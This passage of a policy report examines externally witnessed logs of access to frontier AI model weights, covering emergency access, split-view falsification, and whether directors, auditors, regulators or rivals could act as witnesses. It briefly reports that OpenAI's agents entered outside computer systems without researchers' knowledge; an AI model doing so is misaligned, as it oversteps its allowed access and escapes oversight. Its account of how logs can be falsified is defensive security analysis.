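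The log should also write each entry to disk before it answers, with or without a gate. In Beshane's measurements, the prototype returned a signed receipt in a median of 0.14 milliseconds when it didn't wait for the disk, but a crash could then erase the record. Waiting for the disk raised the median to 16 milliseconds and limited the system to about 242 requests a second. That would be a serious limitation for a chat service that logs every answer, but a weight-access log receives far fewer requests.

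Outages are the main argument against a gate. RAND assumes that these models must be highly available online because customers use them around the clock. If five witnesses are each online 99% of the time and fail independently, a gate that requires four of them will be blocked for almost nine hours a year, and one that requires three will be blocked for about five minutes. The auditor can make up for the weaker rule by requiring all five, as explained earlier. A server that has already loaded the weights keeps running during an outage, so the main danger is a server crashing while the witnesses are unreachable.

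"Break-glass" access is emergency access that bypasses the normal controls. Möller's poster on Sigsum lists it as an example of what a transparency log could record, along with shell access (logging in to a server to give it commands directly), but doesn't describe a design for either. Sigsum's entries suit the purpose because each one has only a checksum, a hash of the signer's public key and a signature, 128 bytes in total. A company could record its emergency logins in a public Sigsum log without revealing what anybody did.

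For the weights, the emergency route could have these rules:

- Two officers must sign the request together, with keys that they keep on separate devices.
- The gate releases the weights only to servers already approved to run the model, and never to outside storage.
- The gate immediately alerts the auditor and a named director over a channel that the developer doesn't run.
- The request must appear in a cosigned head within 24 hours.
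- The auditor reviews every use.

An attacker who can't get past the gate may try to take witnesses offline so that staff get used to the emergency route. Frequent emergencies should therefore worry the auditor even if each has a good explanation.

A developer could use different methods for different kinds of access. Approved servers could continue routine loading without cosignatures, with readers checking afterwards. A copy to any new location would have to wait for cosignatures, because a thief needs to make such a copy. The wait should cause few problems, since these copies are rare and seldom urgent.

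### What witnessing cannot show

Cosignatures do not show that the log includes every access. Mih's draft does not establish that the company appended all its records or that it keeps only one log. *Accountability of Things* (2023), a paper on logs for smart devices, likewise warns that an outside server can't detect a record that an attacker suppressed before it was sent. An engineer might take the weights from a backup disk, an old version on a research computer or the memory of a server that loaded them legitimately. The gate records that this server received the key, but not what somebody did with the weights afterwards.

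Other records can reveal some of these gaps. Copying several terabytes should show up in the network's traffic records, and a cloud provider may keep its own list of who read which files. If the auditor finds a large transfer with no matching log entry, the developer has to explain it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that AI chips occasionally store a signed hash of the part of a model in their memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away. An auditor could compare those hashes with the log and find models running on chips that have no logged request for them. This would work only on chips the developer lets the auditor inspect, so it would not reveal a copy on a thief's own machines.

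A log may also be, in Mih's words, a "perfectly witnessed set of false records". Beshane's prototype, for example, doesn't verify the user identities and timestamps that other programs send it. An accurate record may still mislead. If somebody steals an engineer's password and uses it to copy the weights, the log will correctly show that the engineer's account copied them.

The witnesses also can't tell whether anybody reads the log. Cloudflare's monitor recorded missing data in one of its public logs but alerted nobody, and far fewer people could notice such a lapse in a private log. The auditor could test the monitoring by arranging a harmless but suspicious-looking copy of the weights, with one director's knowledge. If nobody asks about it within a week, the log isn't protecting the weights.

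### What trusted hardware and write-once storage add

Hardware on the operator's side can make it harder to skip an entry or write a false one. *Keys in the Clouds* (2018) describes a server that stores users' cryptographic keys inside a protected area of an Intel processor. Before each use of a key, the server adds a log entry with the time, the type of operation, and the data that went in and came out. If the gate ran this way, an administrator could not release the key to the weights without leaving an entry.

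Hardware can also protect entries that no witness has covered yet. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) describes a scheme in which a hardware security module, a device built to keep keys secret, holds a long random key. The module seals each record with a new piece of the key, then destroys that piece. An intruder who arrives at 10:30 can't change a record from 10:05, because the piece that sealed it no longer exists in the device. Whoever verifies the log needs a copy of the whole key and could use it to forge any record, so the auditor should hold that copy rather than anyone at the developer.

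These protections depend on the device staying secure. OPAQUE acknowledges that attackers have physically broken into confidential-computing chips, and a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the key. Zhang's agent log is built to resist dishonest agents but not an administrator with full control of the computer, and Zhang leaves protected hardware for future work. Protected hardware can prevent some omissions that a witness would never see, but it doesn't replace the outside check against split views.

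Witnesses keep only hashes. If the developer deletes the text of entry 1,001, a cosigned head still proves that an entry existed, but nobody can recover its text. The developer could blame a disk failure. Write-once storage makes that excuse much harder to believe, because it prevents records from being changed or deleted before a set date. Ideally, another company would control the storage. A dishonest developer can still write a false record to it or keep a different version of the log on a second set of disks.

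The storage period should be long because a stolen model may not surface for years. EU law only requires logs from high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, as Zhang notes. Once the period ends, the developer can delete the employees' names without damaging the log. Mih treats deleting a record's content as separate from the log, where the hash remains. If the developer also deletes the entry's random bytes, nobody can guess the name from the hash.

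### What should happen when a witness refuses to cosign?

Mih's draft requires a witness to treat a failed continuity check as evidence that the log has changed, never as an error to retry. This is too strict for the weight-access log. Each new head names the previous one, which the witness compares with the last head it accepted. If the witness's reply got lost and the operator sent the same head again, the comparison would fail, and an honest operator would appear to have changed the log. The C2SP protocol treats a lost reply as routine and lets the operator try again.

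The parties should instead agree on which refusals count as incidents. A refusal counts if the new head is the same size as the last one but has a different root hash, or if it is larger and the operator can't supply a valid consistency proof by the time the next head is due. Either case triggers the four steps below.

The witness saves the refused head, as its agreement with the developer requires, along with the last head it cosigned. Mih recommends that witnesses keep every head they receive for a log, which also helps investigators date the fork. The developer stops the log server and copies its disks and backups before anyone tries to repair it.

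The most likely innocent cause is a restored backup, as it was for Venafi's log. To help rule this out, the developer should provide its restart and backup records, then restore the correct tree. The witness will accept that tree if it extends the last cosigned head. The entries that differ are more informative than the records, because a restored backup can lose entries or add waiting ones in a different order, but it can't change an entry that records a copy to outside storage into one that records a routine backup.

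A lock like Sunlight's makes this accident much less likely. According to *The Sunlight CT log*, each server records its newest signed head in a separate database before publishing it. The database accepts the new head only if the server supplies the current one, so a server restored from an old backup can't continue. A developer that uses this method will find it harder to blame a split view on a backup.

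**Notify named people by a deadline.** The law may not require a report. California's SB 53 gives frontier AI developers 15 days to report certain critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a summary by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The incidents include unauthorised access to model weights, but only if it leads to death or injury. A refused cosignature alone would not qualify, so the deadlines have to come from a contract. For example:

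| Time after the refusal | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | The witness | Sends both heads to the auditor and a named director |
| 3 days | The developer | Explains the cause in writing and supplies its restart and backup records |
| 15 days | The auditor | Reports to the board on whether the evidence supports the explanation |

**Apply consequences agreed in advance.** Nobody can retire a developer's only weight-access log as Chrome retires a web log, and if the board has to invent a penalty during the crisis, management will argue that the case is special. The contract could provide that from the moment of refusal:

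- the auditor withdraws any assurance about the log since the last cosigned head
- the developer makes no copies of the weights outside its production servers
- an outside investigator examines the log at the developer's expense.

These measures should apply whatever the cause, because nobody will know it yet. The auditor's finding can then determine how long they last. If the log can't be repaired, the developer should start a new one whose first entry contains the last cosigned head of the old one, so that the developer can't abandon the earlier history unnoticed.

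### Has any AI developer done this?

No AI developer appears to have announced an externally witnessed log of access to its model weights, based on searches of the web, recent news and research preprints in November 2026. A developer might run one without announcing it, but the log's readers would then need some other way to know who the witnesses are.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI is giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its internal models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The four firms will study how its models behave and whether its safeguards work. None of the assignments ITPro describes covers who has had access to the weights.

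Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that lets a company commit to a model's weights once, then prove that this model wrote a particular reply. This would expose a provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model. A thief running a stolen copy would have no reason to produce such proofs, and the software doesn't record who copied the weights.

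Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend tamper-proof logging, strict access controls and programmes against insider threats to protect AI systems from secret modification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits, the highest of which is continuous verification that can withstand deception by the developer. A witnessed log would help achieve that level. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, argues that no outsider can confirm that a published safety-test transcript is complete.

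The only proposal found for regulators to act as witnesses at AI companies is on an undated web page for a product called Hard Witness. The product logs what a deployed model does, not access to the weights. Software on the company's servers signs each event and makes only outgoing connections, and a group of witnesses signs the log's latest state. Each regulator would hold its own witness key. The page is aimed at AI safety institutes and EU regulators, offers a trial and names no adopter.

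Hard Witness's developers claim that a company that installs it can no longer falsify its audit trail, but the proposed trial requires signatures from only three of five witnesses. At that threshold, one dishonest witness would be enough for a split view. A company that controlled the software on its own servers could also feed it false events, and honest witnesses would sign the result.

Two systems from 2018 deal with logs that outsiders may not read. *VAMS* audits access to confidential data. Its requirements include detecting a log server that shows different histories and keeping audits from revealing which entries are related. *AUDIT* applies similar cryptography to secret surveillance orders in US courts. When a judge issues a secret order, the system posts a binding promise on a public ledger to disclose the order later, according to New Electronics' *Holding law enforcement accountable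 for electronic surveillance*. An AI developer could make a similar promise about its access log, for example by committing to release entries to a regulator after three years.

The cryptography is unlikely to be what holds developers back. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, a RAND paper from June 2026, propose tamper-evident records for software that designs biological sequences. They consider the necessary technology mature and conclude that the primary barriers to deployment are not technical. They name three obstacles:

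- no governance structure exists to run the shared infrastructure
- an audit requirement would burden some researchers more than others
- institutions have limited capacity to review the records and act on them.

This is the team's judgement about its own proposal, and weight-access logs differ in who would bear the cost. Biological design tools have many users, including small laboratories, whereas a few large companies would pay to log access to frontier models. The uneven burden therefore matters less, but the other two obstacles apply in full. Few people outside a developer have both permission to read its access log and the time to do so, and the existing public witnesses are mostly test services.

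Berke and colleagues advise policymakers to commission a governance design before investing further in the technology. For a weight-access log, that means first deciding who will run the witnesses, who will read the entries and what consequences the developer will face if a witness refuses to cosign. A developer that writes the software first will be tempted to run the witnesses itself.

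## Could board members or auditors serve as witnesses?

Board members and auditors can both serve as witnesses, but a board member needs equipment that the developer doesn't run, and an audit firm has to keep witnessing apart from its audits. Readers can put four questions to any candidate before they add its key to their policy:

- Can the operator dismiss it, command it or cut off its money? If so, readers should count it as a colluder when they set their quorum.
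- Can it guard a key and its last tree head for years, and answer every hour? Hourly heads mean 8,760 requests a year, some of them at 3 am on public holidays.
- Is it free to report a mismatch, and does it have a reason to? The C2SP rules let a witness keep quiet, and a confidentiality agreement may oblige it to.
- Could it do harm with what it learns? A fixed schedule and filler entries hide nearly everything from a witness, unless it also reads the log for some other job.

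The readers' policy names each witness's key, so an operator can't secretly replace a witness. The operator may be able to drop one, because a head with four of five signatures still passes. The readers' software should therefore list the witnesses that didn't sign.

### A director with a signing key

An hourly signature has to come from a machine, so a director who agrees to be a witness takes responsibility for one. If it is a company laptop or a server in the company's cloud account, the developer's administrators can copy the key or make the software sign whatever they send it. The operator then controls the director's key, so signatures from even five honest directors with company laptops add no assurance beyond the operator's own signature.

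A device at the director's home avoids this problem but is less reliable. Suppose it is offline 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year, and four professional witnesses are each offline 1% of the time. If failures are unrelated, a 4-of-5 quorum fails for about 22 hours a year, compared with almost nine hours if all five were professionals. If a gate in front of the weights requires that quorum, access is unavailable during those hours. The director also has no staff to notice that the device has stopped or to recover its record after a disk failure.

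Directors also leave office. If five directors held personal keys and three left after the same annual meeting, readers would have to replace three witnesses at once, which is unsafe even when all of them are honest. A director who resigned after a quarrel might take her key with her.

Whether a director has a motive to expose a split view depends on who created it. In the running example, leadership hides the unauthorised copy in entry 1,001 from the board. A director makes a good witness here because she is being deceived. But if the board learns of the theft a week before the company sells shares to the public, and decides to keep it from investors and the regulator, every director would be willing to sign the false tree. The sums at stake can be enormous. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the proceeds of the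 AI developer Anthropic's November 2026 offering at $81.3 billion.

Boards also include the people who run the company. In October 2026, before the listing, Anthropic's chief executive and president held two of its seven board seats, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Even an outside director usually has a duty of confidentiality to the company. She may tell her fellow directors about a refused head, but she could need written permission to tell a regulator.

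### A committee with its own adviser

A committee of outside directors could overcome most of these weaknesses by hiring a technical firm to run the witness. American rules for listed companies already give the audit committee the power to hire its own advisers, and oblige the company to pay them. For the weight-access log, the arrangement could work as follows:

1. The committee signs the contract with the adviser, and only the committee can end it.
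2. The company pays several years' fees in advance, so management can't stop the witness by stopping the payments.
3. The adviser creates the key on its own hardware, where nobody at the developer has an account.
4. If the witness refuses a head, the adviser sends it to every committee member and to the outside auditor at the same moment.
5. The key stays with the adviser when a member leaves the committee.

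This witness would protect against a dishonest administrator, an intruder, an AI agent with access to the log server, or a chief executive acting without the board, but not against a committee that joined the deception, because the adviser takes instructions from the committee. Readers outside the company should therefore treat the witness as a possible colluder and give it one place on a panel whose other members can stop a split view without it.

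### Insisting on other people's signatures

A director is probably more useful as a reader than as a witness. Cosigning gives her no new information, because her software already rejects any tree head that doesn't extend the last one she accepted. Her cosignature helps the other readers by showing them that their tree agrees with hers.

A board member acting as a reader needs her own device that stores the agreed policy and checks a head before each board meeting. It rejects any head without fresh cosignatures from four of the five witnesses. Unlike a witness, she has no signing key to lose and doesn't have to respond to requests at night. If the device breaks, another reader can give her the last head she accepted.

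She also has authority that a witness lacks. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, lets a director examine the company's books and records for a purpose related to her position. She can ask why the log has no valid head and, until she gets an answer, vote against telling customers that the weights are secure. On the web, logs follow the rules because Chrome can stop accepting them. No browser enforces the rules for a private log, and a stubborn director is one of the few people who could.

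### The White House accord

Some AI developers already have board bodies that could do one of these jobs. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Every signatory agrees to have an independent board committee oversee its controls, according to the text in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026). The committee gets reports from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors, and it must make sure the company fixes any problems.

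In this role the committee reads reports and depends on what others choose to include in them. The accord's controls concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems, and its examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. A committee that wanted to know who had copied the weights would have to ask for that separately. It could also ask for cosigned tree heads along with the written reports, which would let it check that the auditor and the security team had worked from the same log.

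### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has more power than the accord requires. *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli*, from the Italian site TecnoAndroid, describes it as the body that can approve or block the release of a new system. It could therefore make a properly witnessed log a condition of release, which is a much stronger sanction than a complaint in the minutes.

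The researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He is only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial arm, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Because the committee is part of the nonprofit, it has some distance from the company's management, but how much depends on how many people sit on both boards.

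Christiano (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026) writes that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders could verify a cosigned tree head without seeing anything confidential, but they would learn only that the log had kept its history. The committee also has reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on staff reports, because staff can't report what they haven't noticed. Raj mentions incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into outside computer systems without the researchers' knowledge.

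### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust is a stronger candidate for witness than an ordinary committee because it is legally separate from the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the company wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while letting it earn profits for investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before it sold shares, says the trustees are meant to be financially disinterested and the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The Tech Portal reported that this majority was four of seven directors after the November listing.

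Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined the trust in October (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), and Anthropic has also announced that it is appointing Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, comments that the trust still looks like a good governance body and not like an AI safety body. That matters little for witnessing, which requires a secure machine and somebody on call, and the trust could pay for both.

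Funding is a larger difficulty. The trust's share carries no economic rights and so pays no dividends, which means the trust would need another source of money for hardware and staff. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, as loops notes, so outsiders can't check whether the company controls the trust's budget or whether trustees may speak to a regulator. Trustees serve one-year terms, so the key would have to belong to the trust rather than to any one trustee.

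Accounts of the trust's power differ. The Swiss magazine Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds that the filing gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, only power over who sits on the board. Mowshowitz reads the same filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that reading is right, the people who control the operator could also remove this witness, but they would need a vote rather than a private order.

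Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust elected both of them, as loops's list of board seats shows, and it can remove them. If the trust and this committee each ran a witness, readers should count the two keys as one vote.

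### What an audit firm offers

Audit firms have much of what directors lack, including technical staff, experience keeping evidence for years, and procedures for guarding clients' secrets. A firm that signed two conflicting histories would also have more to lose than a volunteer, because its other clients pay for its reputation and someone who relied on the log might sue.

However, the client chooses and pays the audit firm. When a listed American company changes its financial auditor, it must announce the change and disclose certain disagreements with the old firm. A firm hired only to witness a log wouldn't have this protection, but its contract could include a similar one. The contract could require both sides to tell every reader why if the developer ended the arrangement.

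Auditors also owe their clients confidentiality, so the contract has to state that the firm may send refused heads to the named readers without asking the client first. If a firm has several AI developers as clients, its witness would see the size of each one's log. Filler entries are the best protection against anyone at the firm comparing those sizes.

### Would witnessing breach the independence rules?

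The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars the firm that audits a listed company's accounts from acting as the company's management, auditing its own work, acting as the company's advocate or having an interest that conflicts with the audit. The firm also may not operate the company's information systems, unless it is reasonable to conclude that the results won't be subject to its audit of the accounts.

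How these rules treat witnessing depends partly on who refuses an uncosigned head. If readers do, the witness only observes, and its signature is a kind of evidence. If a gate does, the developer can't load its weights until the witness has signed, so an audit firm acting as witness is performing a step in its client's daily operations. If the firm later tested that gate, it would be testing its own work.

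An audit firm would find it harder to dismiss an AI developer's access log as irrelevant to the accounts than an ordinary building's door log. The controls that such an audit covers include those that prevent or detect unauthorised use of the company's assets, if the effect on the accounts could be material, and model weights may be the company's most valuable asset. The rules don't mention witnesses, so a cautious firm would ask the SEC's staff before agreeing to be one.

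The developer can avoid the question by dividing the work:

| What the firm already does for the developer | Should it also run a witness? |
|---|---|
| Audits the accounts | No, because it could lose its independence |
| Audits the access log or the gate | Only if another firm tests the witnessing |
| Designed or installed the log | No, because it would be vouching for its own product |
| Nothing else | Yes |

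Firms have a commercial interest in blurring the lines between advising, auditing and witnessing. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026), published in November 2026 by the accounting firm EY, encourages boards to take a more active part in oversight. EY sells both audits and risk consulting. A board that follows this advice may need to hire somebody, and a firm that advises on the controls becomes a worse choice to audit or witness them.

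### A yearly audit and an hourly signature

An auditor can't serve as a witness by visiting once a year. If the auditor cosigned only the December tree head, the operator could keep two trees from January to November and show the false one to everybody who relied on the log during those months. An audit firm acting as a witness has to run an unattended service all year, under a contract separate from any audit.

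The yearly visit is still useful, because in a few days an auditor can check a whole year of other people's witnessing:

1. Get a consistency proof from the head saved at the last audit to the current one.
2. Collect the year's 8,760 hourly heads, check the cosignatures and list any missing hours.
3. Recalculate the root hash of each head from the entries, which exposes any head that doesn't belong to the tree.
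4. Ask every witness directly for the heads it refused during the year.
5. Compare a sample of entries with the storage system's own records.

The fourth step matters because the developer could leave refusals out of the file it prepares. The weakness of a yearly visit is delay. If somebody copies the weights in February and the auditor comes the following January, 11 months may pass before anyone reads the entry and asks about it.

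*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of closing such gaps. Internal auditors check a company's controls and report directly to its board. High-risk areas usually get a review once a year, and even risky industries rarely document quarterly ones. Rapid reviews after an incident take six to eight weeks. The paper considers continuous auditing, in which software tests the controls all the time, most suitable for systems such as logging and access control. The drawbacks of continuous auditing are cost, a shortage of skilled auditors and what the paper calls an "infinite regress", since somebody has to audit the auditing software. For a weight-access log, this software would be the monitor that flags a copy made at 23:51. A witness follows a much simpler rule, so its program is easier to check.

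### Inside or outside the company?

Gomez and colleagues also compare employing internal auditors, hiring an outside firm and combining the two. They prefer an internal head of audit who can bring in specialists. This is a judgement based on professional standards and examples from other industries, not on results from an AI developer.

One argument for employed auditors is that they work inside the company's protected systems, but a witness key kept there is within reach of the people who administer those systems. The objection that outside firms need sensitive data to leave the company doesn't apply to witnessing, because a witness receives only hashes.

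| Who does the internal audit | Main drawback for an audit, according to Gomez and colleagues | What changes for witnessing |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework | The drawback gets worse, because the developer can reach the key |
| Employees with outside specialists | Unclear responsibility for findings | The specialists can hold the key, if the contract says who reports a refusal |
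| An outside firm | Sensitive data leaves the company | The drawback almost disappears, but the firm may still sell the developer other services |

The developer could therefore employ the people who read the log and leave witnessing to outsiders. Internal auditors can see entries that the company would never send to another firm, and they could use the witnesses' signatures to check that their copy of the log matched everyone else's. Gomez and colleagues add that auditors who have recently worked on a control need a cooling-off period before they review it, so an engineer who helped build the log shouldn't move straight to auditing it.

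### What laws and agreements provide

Lawmakers have started to create a role for AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An auditor could use one to test a weight-access log and its witnesses, but the requirement would not oblige anyone to sign the log's head between audits. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, which could help readers find firms to approach. Being listed would not show that a firm could keep a signing key safe or answer requests at night.

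A European code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models has signatories decide who is responsible for assessing their controls and report the results to their boards. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code lets each company choose either an employee or an outsider as the assessor.

The White House accord has companies work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, which might include the evaluators some developers have promised to embed in their offices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the text does not require that auditor to see any tree other than the one the company shows it. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could start by requiring auditors to get tree heads directly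 from the witnesses.

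## Could regulators, rival developers or other outsiders serve as witnesses?

Regulators, rival developers, evaluators and universities could serve as witnesses for a weight-access log, but readers shouldn't rely on any one of them alone. A government may want to hide that someone accessed the weights, a rival may keep quiet in return for a favour, and evaluators often depend on the developer for their access. The same four criteria apply to them as to directors and auditors: independence from the operator, reliability, freedom to report a mismatch, and what they could do with what they learn.

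### What three public bodies can do now

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the most powerful models for dangerous abilities. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The government has since promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

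The institute can't compel a developer to do anything. In October 2026 ministers were still examining stronger legal protections, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). When Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned in November that AI might escape human control, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

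The American equivalent began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and puts its funding at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget. The American center has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Hurel and colleagues write that its 2025 mandate focuses on national security, including hidden back doors in adversaries' AI systems.

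The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much more legal power. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, not all of them technical. Signatories to a code of practice under the Act commit to giving independent evaluators enough access, but Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled how much is enough. Signatories also commit to reporting a theft of model weights within five days of learning of it, so the office already has a reason to care about access logs.

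A witness would need much less access than an outsider who examines a model. Hurel and colleagues, whose study had Google's support, list seven security risks of such examinations, including theft of the model and evaluators who keep their access after the job ends. Most of these don't apply to a witness, which has no access to the model. The main remaining risk is stolen credentials, because a thief with the witness's key could sign in its name.

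### Is a government witness independent?

A developer can't dismiss a public body or stop its pay. A public body is also likely to outlast an audit contract, and governments have secure buildings and experience guarding secrets. If the EU AI Office received a refused head, it could demand an explanation and fine a developer that withheld one, while the British and American bodies could only ask for an explanation.

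A public body can do this work. NIST, the US standards agency where the American centre began, runs a public service that signs and publishes a new random number every minute, each linked by a hash to the one before.

However, government agencies can change every few years. The American centre's names and mandate have changed with the country's politics, and a reorganisation could leave its signing key without an owner. The agreement with the readers should name who inherits the key or require the agency to retire it. A witness can run unattended during a government shutdown, such as the 43-day US shutdown in late 2025, but somebody has to be available to restart it if it stops.

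Government computers are also not always secure. A cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry forced services offline in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A month earlier, a flaw in the programming language PHP had led to 32 government services going offline temporarily. A public body should therefore run its witness on a dedicated machine that shares nothing with its department's other systems.

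Politics could also interfere. In September 2026, Jade Leung became both vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to the British government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are to invest up to £200 million in a new British biosecurity laboratory, twice the government's share, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*. Ministers who want such investment may be reluctant to embarrass the companies.

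Ministers would have little discretion over a witness, because its software follows a fixed rule. Officials could help a developer split its log only by breaking that rule, which would leave signed evidence against them. A minister could more easily tell the institute to switch the witness off or keep quiet about a head it had refused to sign, but readers of the log would notice the missing signature in either case.

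### When the government wants an access hidden

Suppose a security agency gets a secret court order to copy a model's weights, and the order forbids the developer to tell its auditor. As with a theft, no witness could detect a false record if the developer has only one tree. But if the developer's security team would notice the copy and has to see the true entry, the operator needs a second tree that hides the copy from the auditor. A witness run by the same government might then sign both trees.

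Governments have given technology companies secret orders. In early 2025 the British Home Office ordered Apple to provide access to its customers' encrypted backups, and the law barred Apple from confirming that the order existed. The public learned of the order from the press.

A similar gag order could stop a private witness from disclosing that it refused to sign a head, but it is less clear that a court could force the witness to sign a false one. The witness could therefore withhold its signature, and readers would see that it was missing. A public body has less protection, because the government that wants the access hidden also employs the people who hold the signing key.

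A government that runs a witness may also be the one trying to steal the weights. RAND's report on protecting weights treats state intelligence services as the most capable attackers, and an intelligence service may find it easier to ask another agency of its own government for help than to break into that agency's systems. In 2013, NIST told people to stop using a random-number generator from its own standards after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had built a back door into it. Readers who fear that a particular government might copy the weights should count every witness it runs as colluding.

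### What witnesses in several countries would change

A court order has no direct force abroad, so a government that wanted a log to show two different histories would need help from other governments. This protection is weaker among close allies. Britain and the United States share intelligence through Five Eyes, and the British institute began testing the latest models in October after working with the US government. Readers who worry about American agencies should therefore count the two countries' bodies as one witness. The EU AI Office or the AI safety institutes of Japan or Singapore would be more independent of those agencies.

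Where a witness is hosted also matters. If a European witness runs on an American company's cloud service, an American court can send its order to that company.

Foreign witnesses also bring risks. A foreign government might tell its institute to stop signing during a trade dispute, so the quorum must be reachable without that institute's signature. A developer's home government may also object to a foreign state watching the log of a strategically important company, although hourly heads and filler entries reveal little.

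### A vendor's proposal

Hard Witness, the product described earlier, already has a proposed role for regulators. In a sales pitch to safety institutes, its vendor suggests a trial of four to six weeks in which an institute would hold at least one of five witness keys, and estimates the work at about one engineer-week. The vendor lists the part of the product that carries the data as deployed, but lists the witness program as "code-complete".

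The proposal gives an institute less than it seems to, because any three of the five signatures are enough and the operator could leave the institute out of every quorum. An institute that takes part should reject any head without its own cosignature, ask for a quorum of four, and find out who holds the other keys.

### Rival developers

Rival developers have engineers on call at all hours and know what a stolen model is worth. They would also gain customers by exposing a competitor's false log.

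Competing companies already check one another's certificate logs. Google and DigiCert both issue web certificates, and Google's Chrome team has retired several of DigiCert's logs. But those logs are public, so anyone can check an accusation by downloading the entries. An accusation about a private log would have to rest on signed heads and consistency proofs.

A rival serving as a witness can do only limited damage with false alarms. It can't forge conflicting heads. It could falsely claim that a consistency proof had failed, but an honest operator can settle the dispute in minutes by sending the proof to every reader.

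A hostile rival could harm a developer by switching off its own witness in the week of the developer's product launch. If a gate blocks access to the model weights until a quorum of witnesses has cosigned, the developer must be able to reach that quorum without any of its rivals.

### Silence between rivals

Developers could witness one another's logs without paying each other. But two developers would then each hold information that could hurt the other, and they could agree not to disclose it.

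If a rival refuses to sign a false head but doesn't report it, its silence alone doesn't produce a split view, because the head still lacks the rival's signature. But the silence could delay an investigation, so the witness program should send refused heads to the auditor without waiting for a manager's decision.

Developers can also witness each other's logs in a ring instead of in pairs. If company A witnesses B's log, B witnesses C's and C witnesses A's, no two companies hold evidence against each other. All three might still agree to keep quiet if the same intruder had stolen from them all.

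Rivals would study whatever they learned from the log. Even with filler entries, an unusually busy hour, a missed head or a sudden change of key would suggest that something had gone wrong, and a competitor could use that to win customers or recruit staff. AI companies are wary of much smaller overlaps. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that the measures under discussion included barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

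### Competition law

Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another and forbids many agreements to shut out a competitor. A witness receives no prices, customer names or product plans, so the information itself should raise few concerns. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, so companies now have less guidance to rely on.

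A gate that blocks a model from loading without witness signatures creates a more serious problem, because rivals could stop a competitor from loading its own model by refusing to sign. If two rivals stopped signing on the same day, it could look like a boycott. Developers can reduce the risk by using the public C2SP protocol, writing down the permitted grounds for refusal, and accepting any qualified developer on the same terms. They should also keep sales and product staff away from the system.

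### What rivals have done together so far

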